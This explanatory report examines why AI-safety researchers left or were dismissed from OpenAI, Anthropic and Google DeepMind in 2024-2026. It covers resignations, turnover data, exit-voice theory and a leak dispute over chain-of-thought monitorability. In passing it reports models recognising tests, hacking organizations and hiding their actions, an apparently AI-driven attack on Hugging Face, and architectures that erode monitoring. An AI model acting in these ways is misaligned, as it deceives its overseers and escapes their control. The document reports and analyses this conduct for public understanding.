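Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence. The team ended when he left, and OpenAI moved its members to other teams.

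In September 2024 OpenAI set up another group, called Mission Alignment, and in February 2026 Platformer reported that the company had disbanded it. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization at a fast-moving company and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. It said the team of six or seven people had helped employees and the public understand its mission, so the group's work was quite different from Superalignment's technical research on how to control models.

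OpenAI's explanation is partly reasonable. A researcher who moves to another team takes her knowledge with her, and she may be more useful working alongside the people who train the models. But a separate team has its own budget and a leader who can argue with other leaders. Researchers who work for product managers may find it harder to insist on research that delays a product.

Of the three, Superalignment comes closest to an internal breakdown. Its leader left, saying he had reached a breaking point with the company's management, and the team then ceased to exist. Nothing comparable is known about the other two.

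### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* the next day that the post had more than 115 million views.

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* describes him as a mathematician who won two medals for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, worked in commodity trading and joined OpenAI in 2023. He had thought governments could step in if AI became too dangerous, but the models' mathematical ability improved faster than he expected.

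In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found its safety work sincere, but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He shared his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety role, but decided against it. "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race," he said.

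He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces the whole thread.

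These charges call for different remedies. If OpenAI's staff underestimate the danger, better information might change what they do. Anthropic's staff, on Coxon's account, already have the information, so only a change in their rivals' behaviour or in the law would help. He was fairly hopeful about agreements between American companies because he thought the attack on Hugging Face had made them more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and said that doing so might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

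He did not accuse Anthropic of any specific misconduct. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he called both companies' safety work inadequate under such pressure, but did not say it was fake. He mostly gave his judgement of plans that both companies had announced, though many newspapers call him a whistleblower.

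Part of his case is about the opacity of the models. In the thread, he asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent model "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He told Mills that it was now "just a daily fact" that models knew when someone was testing them. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, he said developers did not know how to prevent models from developing their own goals and had no safeguards to stop models from acting on those goals (The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). He thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI on its current path.

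According to Mills, he reached his breaking point because the models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. Opacity alone doesn't explain the timing, since nobody fully understood OpenAI's models in 2023 either, and he worked on them for about three years. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* also attributes his urgency to where he thought the industry was heading. He believed it was on course for some of the most aggressive forecasts, in which events could already be out of control by the end of 2027.

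He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

### How Anthropic's staff and the companies responded

People leaving AI companies had given public warnings before, but this time two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

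Hubinger also said he considered the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence that could emerge if AI systems improve themselves, so he and Coxon were mostly talking about systems that do not exist yet.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He said that more senior employees were more concerned and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

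Their posts support Coxon's claim that people inside Anthropic take the danger seriously. The posts are weaker evidence that the danger is as large as those people think, because colleagues who read the same papers and talk every day can easily share a mistake.

Researchers outside the companies have given similar figures. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about such an outcome from losing control of AI. The more specific outcome can't be more likely than the general one, so the numbers are probably best read as a sign of serious concern, not as measurements. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) gives Hubinger's number, without attributing it to Hubinger, as the reason that Coxon quit.

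*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) and The National both reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to questions. Neither company seems to have published a detailed reply to Coxon's charges since. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development and for independent auditors with the same access as an employee. His proposals partly matched what Coxon wanted, but the resignation may have had little to do with them, because Amodei had been calling for government vetting of new models before Coxon left.

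### Others who said the systems are not understood

Chughtai and Engels, who had both worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, published their reasons within a week of Coxon's post.

Chughtai called the current understanding of alignment "extremely rudimentary". According to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), he thought the attack on Hugging Face offered a glimpse of what a superintelligent system might do if it did not follow human intentions. He feared humanity was running out of time, and wanted companies to slow down, coordinate and be more open about their work.

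Engels wrote about his resignation about three weeks after leaving. He had enjoyed his job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He saw a "terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years, though he said he did not know the exact probability. He was especially worried that companies would let AI build its own successors before anyone knew how to do so safely. He pointed to reports of models hacking organizations and hiding what they had done. He said these incidents might not be major threats in themselves, but they cast doubt on whether today's models are safe enough to start building their successors. He wanted developers to have more time and to spend it on "actually knowing how aligned current systems are".

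Engels then joined METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether current safeguards are sufficient. DeepMind lost a safety researcher, but his move may still improve overall understanding of AI models if METR gets good enough access to them.

Saunders, one of the earlier departures, said in an interview that NDTV quotes, "We fundamentally don't know how AI works inside." He also compared OpenAI to the Titanic and complained that its culture made thorough safety testing difficult.

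Saunders, Coxon, Chughtai and Engels all gave poor understanding or control of AI as a reason for leaving. Each also objected to the companies' speed or priorities. This combination makes sense, because a researcher who thinks a model is poorly understood can stay at the company and study it, as many do. Leaving looks more attractive to someone who expects the company to build the next model before that research is done.

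McCoy's reasons overlap with theirs but are less about whether anyone can explain the models. Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा* reports that McCoy feared permanent human powerlessness more than extinction, with people ruled by machines much like animals in a zoo. McCoy thought AI was improving too fast and that voluntary restraint by companies would not be enough. McCoy was also organizing a conference on how humans and AI could develop together, and the response to it encouraged McCoy to leave and work on the subject full-time.

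Sharma's letter is quite vague, though it is often cited as another warning about uncontrollable AI. He wrote that the "world is in peril" and blamed a series of connected crises, including AI. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was at Anthropic to let values govern actions, and that people there faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he named no decision he disagreed with. His complaint seems to be about the company's conduct under pressure rather than a failure to understand its models.

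### Advertising, military work and career moves

Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the New York Times. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that a company dependent on advertising would eventually use this information to manipulate them. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but she objected to the business model because of its incentives, which she thought she understood very well. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but worried about later ones.

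At Google DeepMind, several people left over military contracts. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings. Turner resigned in June, by his own account because of that contract, and later wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal. He had worked on AI safety for more than two years, so anyone counting departures by job title would probably list him among those who feared AI was uncontrollable.

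Liguori's last day was 20 October. She had spent three years using machine learning to help electricity grids route power more efficiently. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that an interviewer asked how her reasons differed from those of people who feared superintelligence. She said the danger was "a specific human choice" to put AI into military systems without limits, and that attention to rogue models let company leaders escape responsibility. She also accused Google of complicity in genocide in Gaza through its work for the Israeli government. Israel strongly rejects the charge of genocide, and Google rejects the claim that its technology is being used to harm civilians.

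Sofia Liguori, who left Google DeepMind over the military use of AI, wrote in her farewell letter that she no longer believed the technology would benefit society overall (quoted in Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare*, 2026). Her argument does not depend on whether engineers understand the models, so a perfectly predictable targeting system would presumably have troubled her just as much.

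The reasons given by Kirsch, who left earlier in October, are harder to classify. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that he considered current models "not robust enough" for military use. He also complained that Google seemed to have little ability to monitor its models after handing them over. The immediate cause of this control problem is secrecy. Even if Google's engineers could explain everything a model did in their own offices, they could not check what it was doing on a classified military network.

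Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its AI principles, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. It said staff had dedicated channels for raising concerns and its policies prohibited retaliation. Google had previously said its military agreements restricted mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The departing researchers doubted that such restrictions would work where Google could not see how the military was using its models.

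Some people left without stating a complaint. Wu and Ba left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, within about a day of each other in February 2026, and by then half of its twelve founders had gone. Wu wrote that it was time for his next chapter. Ba thanked Musk and predicted that AI would soon begin to improve itself, which he seemed to look forward to. Musk said he had reorganized the company and parted ways with some people as a result, so the departures may not all have been voluntary.

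Researchers also move between AI companies. Alberto cites Andrej Karpathy, who went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk and went from Anthropic to OpenAI. He argues that the press prefers to cover these moves rather than permanent departures from the industry, so many more people like Coxon may have left unnoticed. He may be right, but the number is hard to estimate.

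### Whether safety staff leave unusually often

A few alarming resignations mean little unless we know how many people would leave anyway. If a company employs 200 safety researchers and 11% of them leave each year for ordinary reasons, it will lose about 22 a year, and the press could easily write about three of those departures in one month.

The best public figures on turnover probably come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data. Its *State of Talent Report* (2025) estimates how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. The last column shows the equivalent yearly losses, assuming people leave at a steady rate.

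| Company | Still there after two years | Approximate loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

These figures cover all staff and predate the events of 2026. They also can't tell a resignation from a dismissal.

The best-known figure for departures among safety staff comes from Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that departures that year had left about 16. That is a loss of about 47%, slightly less than the "more than half" that Obsolete attributes to Fortune's report. Kokotajlo did not think those who left had coordinated, and described people individually giving up.

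A group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year at OpenAI's general departure rate of 18%, but this group lost about 14 in eight months. Even if his estimate is off by a sizeable amount, safety staff seem to have left OpenAI unusually often in 2024.

There are reasons to be careful about Kokotajlo's estimate. He was a critic of the company and relied on what he knew of his former colleagues. He also had to decide who counted as working on AGI safety, and someone who moved to another team could look like a departure. The departures were linked, because the Superalignment team lost both its leaders and was then dissolved, which would make people leave any team.

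Obsolete offers another, less convincing sign of upheaval at OpenAI. In November 2023, more than 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return, and less than a year later most of its employees were new. But the company had grown to 1,700 employees by then, so 930 of them (55%) would have been new even if nobody had left.

The 2026 data are not enough to determine whether safety staff leave more often than their colleagues. That would require knowing how many safety researchers each company had at the start of the year and how many resigned, along with the same figures for other researchers of similar seniority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish any of these figures.

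## Staying or leaving, and what a resignation shows

A researcher who thinks her company is building something dangerous can resign, or stay and object. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman tried to explain which option people choose when an organization gets worse, and which is more likely to improve it.

### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though they faced competition from lorries and were losing customers to them. He concluded that the competition was part of the problem. The customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railways lost the people who would have complained the loudest. The managers did not much mind losing the revenue because the government covered their losses.

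He thought the same could happen to state schools if the parents who care most about quality are the first to pay for private ones. Voice takes effort and may achieve nothing, while leaving is easy if there is a good alternative. An organization with attractive rivals can therefore lose its most able critics early in a decline, when they could still help.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Anthropic later hired Jan Leike and John Schulman from OpenAI too. Their knowledge stayed in the industry, but OpenAI had fewer people left to argue with its managers.

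Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes a person stay longer than she otherwise would, usually in the hope of improving things. It gives her time to object. But her objections carry more weight if she might leave, because managers can safely ignore someone who never will. Suppose delaying a release for more tests would cost a company $3 million, and losing a researcher would cost it $10 million. If her managers think there is more than a 30% chance she will resign over the tests, delaying is cheaper. If she made the same threat before the last four releases and stayed each time, they will probably put the chance much lower.

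Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, thinks AI companies respond to this kind of pressure. He believes they fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. However, he is campaigning for more such pressure, and his claim that it has worked well covers pressure from journalists and advocates as well as staff.

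A railway customer who switches to lorries no longer suffers from bad trains, but a researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone is in just as much danger after she resigns from an AI company. Hirschman discussed cases like hers, and thought that people who leave should go on fighting the organization from outside. He also warned that concern about the harm an organization does can keep people in it too long, because they tell themselves that things would be even worse without them. He was thinking of officials who disliked the Vietnam War but did not resign in protest from President Johnson's administration.

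### Later tests of the theory

Richard Freeman found in *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market* (1980) that American workers with a union quit less often than similar workers without one, even at the same pay. Unions give workers a way to complain, so the finding supports the idea that people leave less when they have a voice. But unions also win benefits for long service, which give workers another reason to stay.

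Evidence is mixed on whether employees who can easily leave are less likely to speak up. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) found that people with better alternatives were more inclined both to leave and to speak up. This fits Hirschman's point about credible threats better than his worry about losing critics. However, *Quitting Before Leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) found that employees thinking of leaving spoke up less because they already felt detached. A company may therefore stop hearing from a critic months before she resigns.

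In a study of restaurants, *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (McClean, Burris and Detert, 2013) found that turnover was higher where employees spoke up more, but only where managers were unwilling or unable to act on what they said. This supports one link in the supposed spiral, from unresolved disagreement to departures, although restaurant complaints are usually much easier to settle than disputes about an AI model.

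When some people leave, those who stay can also become more willing to speak up. In *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action*, Pfaff and Kim (2003) found that emigration at first encouraged protest during the East German revolution of 1989, because it showed people how unhappy their neighbours were. Where too many people left, protest declined because fewer remained to organize it. Similarly, one resignation at a company might embolden colleagues, but a mass departure could leave nobody to object.

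### The case for leaving

The usual argument for resigning from an AI company has three premises:

1. The employee's work speeds up something dangerous.
2. She has little influence over the danger from inside.
3. Her departure would tell the public something it needs to know.

The first premise is more plausible for some jobs than for others. Coxon's work on pretraining helped make models more capable, but a safety researcher less obviously speeds up the danger. Even in Coxon's case, a defender of staying can object that a rival would build much the same model a few months later, so his work mostly affects which company gets there first. This objection is serious, but it assumes that the rival would work at the same speed whatever Coxon's company did.

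The difficulty with the second premise is that most employees have little influence on an ordinary day but may have a great deal on rare occasions, such as when a manager needs them to approve a test result. Someone who has resigned will not be there on those occasions. Boisjoly and his colleagues failed to stop the Challenger launch, but for part of the evening before, they had persuaded their company to oppose it, which a former employee could hardly have done.

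Employees may be able to inform the public without leaving. Hubinger and Marks confirmed much of Coxon's warning in public posts while still working at Anthropic. Marks added that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). But both were responding to a resignation, and might have said nothing that day without it.

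The public learns very little from some resignations. Landymore called Sharma's letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Doom and Gloom*. Sharma wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say an honest goodbye and had not expected so many people to read the letter.

### The case for staying

People who stay often argue that someone less careful would take their job. If a researcher speeds up a project by ten days a year and her replacement would speed it up by eight, her leaving slows the project by only two days a year. If the replacement also cares less about safety, her leaving may do more harm than good.

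Almost anyone could use this argument to justify almost any job. It also assumes that the replacement wasn't already working elsewhere. If he comes from another AI company, that company now has a vacancy, and so on until someone new enters the field or a post stays empty. The industry may therefore slow down by more than two days, though probably by less than ten.

A better argument for safety researchers to stay is that they need access. The most capable models are often unreleased, so most outsiders can't study them. Marks told readers that he stays because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. A critic could answer that good safety research may also help a dangerous project continue, because the company can point to it when asking the public for trust. Coxon turned down a safety role for roughly this reason. The objection is weaker when the research finds faults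 that delay a model.

Insiders may also notice problems before anyone else, but only if the company lets them see what it is doing. Wiblin's main example is a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated privately. It would have let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Wiblin thinks the secrecy made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object. After the text leaked, it drew strong public criticism, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limited the powers of the states.

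In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026), the pen name of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a position between the two camps. He is unsure whether it can be right to build something that threatens everyone's life because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. This suggests that people who stay could usefully ask themselves whether they can name anything they have done in the past year to change those circumstances. Asking this would also guard against the self-deception that Hirschman described.

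### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built infrastructure for its researchers. He resigned around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

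His argument begins with a belief he considers sincere, that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to handle AI well. If so, keeping Anthropic ahead does good, and any safety measure that would make the company fall behind becomes harder to justify. But when Anthropic pushes ahead, it puts pressure on OpenAI and Google to do the same. Chinese companies can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

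He thinks the belief also gives Anthropic a reason to distrust its rivals. He wrote that "the more charitable Anthropic becomes" towards them, the harder it is to defend its own acceleration on safety grounds. In his view, this distrust has held back cooperation between companies and with China.

As evidence, he describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first it was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also gave up a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, a change that Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, dates to February 2026.

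These changes are good evidence that Anthropic relaxed some of its limits, but weaker evidence that it sped up everyone else, because that depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done without it. OpenAI released ChatGPT several months before Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, and both rivals had strong commercial reasons to compete anyway. Zarkesh is probably right that Anthropic added to the pressure, but it is hard to say how much.

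Amodei has long defended his strategy as a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt the leader's safety practices. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, Zarkesh replied that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you want to influence. Some evidence counts against this. He credits Anthropic with bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company, and by November OpenAI had evaluators whom Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded".

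Zarkesh wants the companies to build enough trust to agree on how to slow down, and he wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more. He called OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores a "true olive branch", because companies guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no promise that others would publish theirs. He conceded that OpenAI may favour a limit based on perplexity because it would benefit from one, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. He worries that there will be reasonable arguments against any limit, and that Anthropic may not be able to tell whether it finds them convincing because they are good or because accepting them would protect its lead.

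One objection is that distrust of OpenAI may be justified. Zarkesh said he understood the historical reasons for it and had once feared OpenAI's carelessness himself, but now thought he had been too prejudiced against Altman. His change of mind is not evidence that Altman will keep an agreement. Outside evaluators would reduce the need for trust, though Zarkesh expects that some questions would still depend on each company's good faith.

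Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report that Faisal cites. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published an essay around the same time, but neither was a reply to the letter. Mathur (2026) compared the two essays in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone*. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both wanted developers to meet safety requirements before passing each new capability threshold. Amodei also wanted governments to be able to block the training or release of a model, which OpenAI's essay did not address. Anthropic said it had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Zarkesh complained that Amodei had dealt with OpenAI's disclosure in a single dismissive sentence.

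The letter also bears on whether insiders are the first to see problems. Zarkesh called Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, but wrote that he did not realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he left. That is a good reason for employees to talk to people elsewhere, as he urged his former colleagues to do. But he spent the next three months talking to staff at rival companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and they have biases too. His complaint is mostly about competition, so his departure is weak evidence that people leave because the models are poorly understood.

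### What outsiders can infer from a resignation

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI company has a serious hazard it has not solved. She also thinks that somebody will resign publicly within a year with a probability of 60% if the hazard exists and 30% if it does not. These numbers are only for illustration. If she then hears of a public resignation, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of the hazard:

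(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3

In a hypothetical group of 100 such companies, 20 have the hazard, and 12 of those have a public resignation. The other 80 do not have the hazard, but 24 of them have a public resignation anyway. So 12 of the 36 companies with a resignation have the hazard. A resignation therefore raises the probability of the hazard from 20% to about 33%, but the company is still more likely than not to be free of it.

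A specific, checkable claim could change the outsider's estimate a lot. Suppose the person who resigned says the company released a model after it had failed a particular test, and gives the date. The outsider thinks an investigation would confirm such a claim half the time if the hazard exists, but only 5% of the time if it does not. If the investigation confirms the claim, her probability that the hazard exists rises from one in three to about 83%. If it does not, her probability falls to about 21%, almost where she started.

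Coxon made no such claim about Anthropic, so his resignation is more like the first step of the example. It mainly shows that a well-informed person took the danger very seriously. It adds little evidence about whether anyone knows how to align superintelligence, because Hubinger has said openly that Anthropic has no plan for this yet.

Selection makes a resignation weaker evidence, because outsiders hear about the few people who resign publicly and not about the thousands who don't. Suppose the company is ten times as large, and each tenth of it has the same 60% or 30% chance of a public resignation, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is then almost 100% if the hazard exists (1 − 0.4¹⁰) and about 97% if it does not (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Hearing that somebody has resigned therefore barely raises the probability of the hazard above 20%. The outsider would learn more by finding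 out whether an unusual number of people had left.

But counting resignations can also mislead if the people who resign influence one another. If each resignation is twice as likely when the hazard exists as when it doesn't, two independent resignations would raise the probability of the hazard from 20% to 50%. If the second person left only because the first did, the probability should stay at about 33%, where the first resignation put it. Coxon's post may have affected when Chughtai and Engels published their reasons, but it can't have caused Engels to resign, since he had already left. All three could still have been influenced by the same colleagues.

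Money can make a resignation more or less convincing. Coxon left Anthropic before he owned any of his shares in the company, which cost him a lot of money. He kept his OpenAI shares but criticized that company just as publicly. Mills suggests that other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably kept their shares. Leaving cost them less money, though their reasons may be just as sincere.

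Large gains from shares can also make resignations more common whether or not a hazard exists. Anthropic was due to go public on 19 November 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose the new wealth raises the chance of a public resignation to 80% if the hazard exists and 65% if it doesn't. A resignation should then raise an observer's estimate of the probability of the hazard from 20% to only about 24%.

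A former employee's new job also affects how far to trust their criticism. Someone who joins a rival has a reason to describe the old company as careless, and someone who starts a campaign benefits from attention. Leike's move to Anthropic is a reason to look for OpenAI's records before relying on his complaint about computing power, though it does not make the complaint false.

Companies have reasons to interpret a resignation favourably. According to So8res, when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

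The absence of public resignations is also evidence. In the original example, a year without one would lower the probability of the hazard from 20% to 12.5%. But if staff have so much to lose that the chance of a public resignation is 10% with the hazard and 5% without it, a year without one lowers the probability only to 19%.

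## Dismissal, secrecy and disputed departures

When a technology company dismisses an employee, the two sides usually give different explanations, and outsiders often can't check either because the evidence is confidential. Google and OpenAI have had several such disputes since 2020. The most prominent case came around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had been trying to keep its models monitorable.

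### When the warning is also a trade secret

An AI researcher may find it much harder than a car engineer to warn of a danger without revealing a trade secret. If the engineer discovers that the brakes on a new car fail in the rain, she can tell a regulator without revealing how the brakes work, and the news is of little use to a rival's engineers. But if the researcher fears that a new architecture lets a model reason without writing anything down, she can't explain the fear properly without describing the architecture, which may also be why the model outperforms its competitors.

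In American law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The researcher can avoid revealing one by being vague, but nobody can check a statement like "Models are getting harder to monitor" against a particular model. "Our next model runs its layers twice before it writes a token" is specific enough to check, but a rival could also try the technique.

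Companies have good reasons to guard such details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports three recent cases. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Later that month a security start-up said it had hacked Anthropic and reached internal channels where staff discussed sensitive details of its models, though Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

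Leaks can also make AI less safe. An attacker who knows how a company monitors its models can look for gaps. And if a leak reveals an architecture that makes models more capable but harder to monitor, other companies may copy it.

The company decides what counts as sensitive, so it can apply the label to evidence of its own mistakes. Even a clear rule, applied honestly, can keep important evidence from an assessor. In October, Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR but to withhold model architectures because these had a high risk of leaking. The precaution is sensible, but an assessor may need to know the architecture to judge how far to trust a model's written reasoning.

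Employees can also break a confidentiality rule without giving away a secret. For example, a researcher might use an unapproved app to discuss an approved document with an approved outsider. Rivals learn nothing from this, but her employer can still legitimately complain, because it can't check what else she sent.

### The three researchers and the leak investigation

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor the chain of thought. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak, Balesni and Wang all later worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak helped look for the cause of the drop in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, worked on monitorability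 and took part in the same investigation. Wang co-led the programme that produced OpenAI's safety cases. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that reason longer while writing less down. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had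 authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

METR also hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. He communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

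On 1 September The Information published its article about the new technique in Astra. Within weeks OpenAI began to investigate the leak. Its security team called in Wang, Korbak and Balesni, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had used disappearing messages when writing to him. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

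Disappearing messages would help someone hide a leak, but they also protect ordinary conversations if someone steals or hacks a phone. Korbak called them a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. OpenAI could reasonably be annoyed that it could not check what its staff had told an outsider during a leak investigation, but deleting messages does not show what was in them. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

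### The reasons each researcher says OpenAI gave

The three describe different explanations, which Understanding AI set side by side:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organizations, so OpenAI no longer trusted him | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
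| Wang | She had accessed an executive's e-mail | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Wang says the executive's messages appeared in her phone's inbox alongside her own. She opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive within minutes and again asked the IT department to remove her access. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. Presumably the company objected to how Wang had used it, but it has not said what she did wrong.

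OpenAI gave different reasons for dismissing the three employees, which could happen whether the reasons were genuine or invented. Three people can each break a different rule, and investigators looking for one offence often find another. But a company looking for an excuse to dismiss three critics would probably also end up with unrelated reasons.

### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not name the researchers when it first announced the dismissals on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes OpenAI's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

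A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it they denied leaking to The Information and said they had no motive to. They had been trying to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable architectures, and they thought the article had undermined that work. They also argued that OpenAI was still writing its rules for outside investigators during the Hugging Face investigation, so conduct that had been normal became grounds for dismissal a month later.

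They did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to do three things:

1. Keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
2. Preserve the monitorability of its models, and not make it worse for as long as OpenAI relies on it for safety.
3. Support open discussion between its researchers and outside ones, with clear rules about how staff may work with safety organizations.

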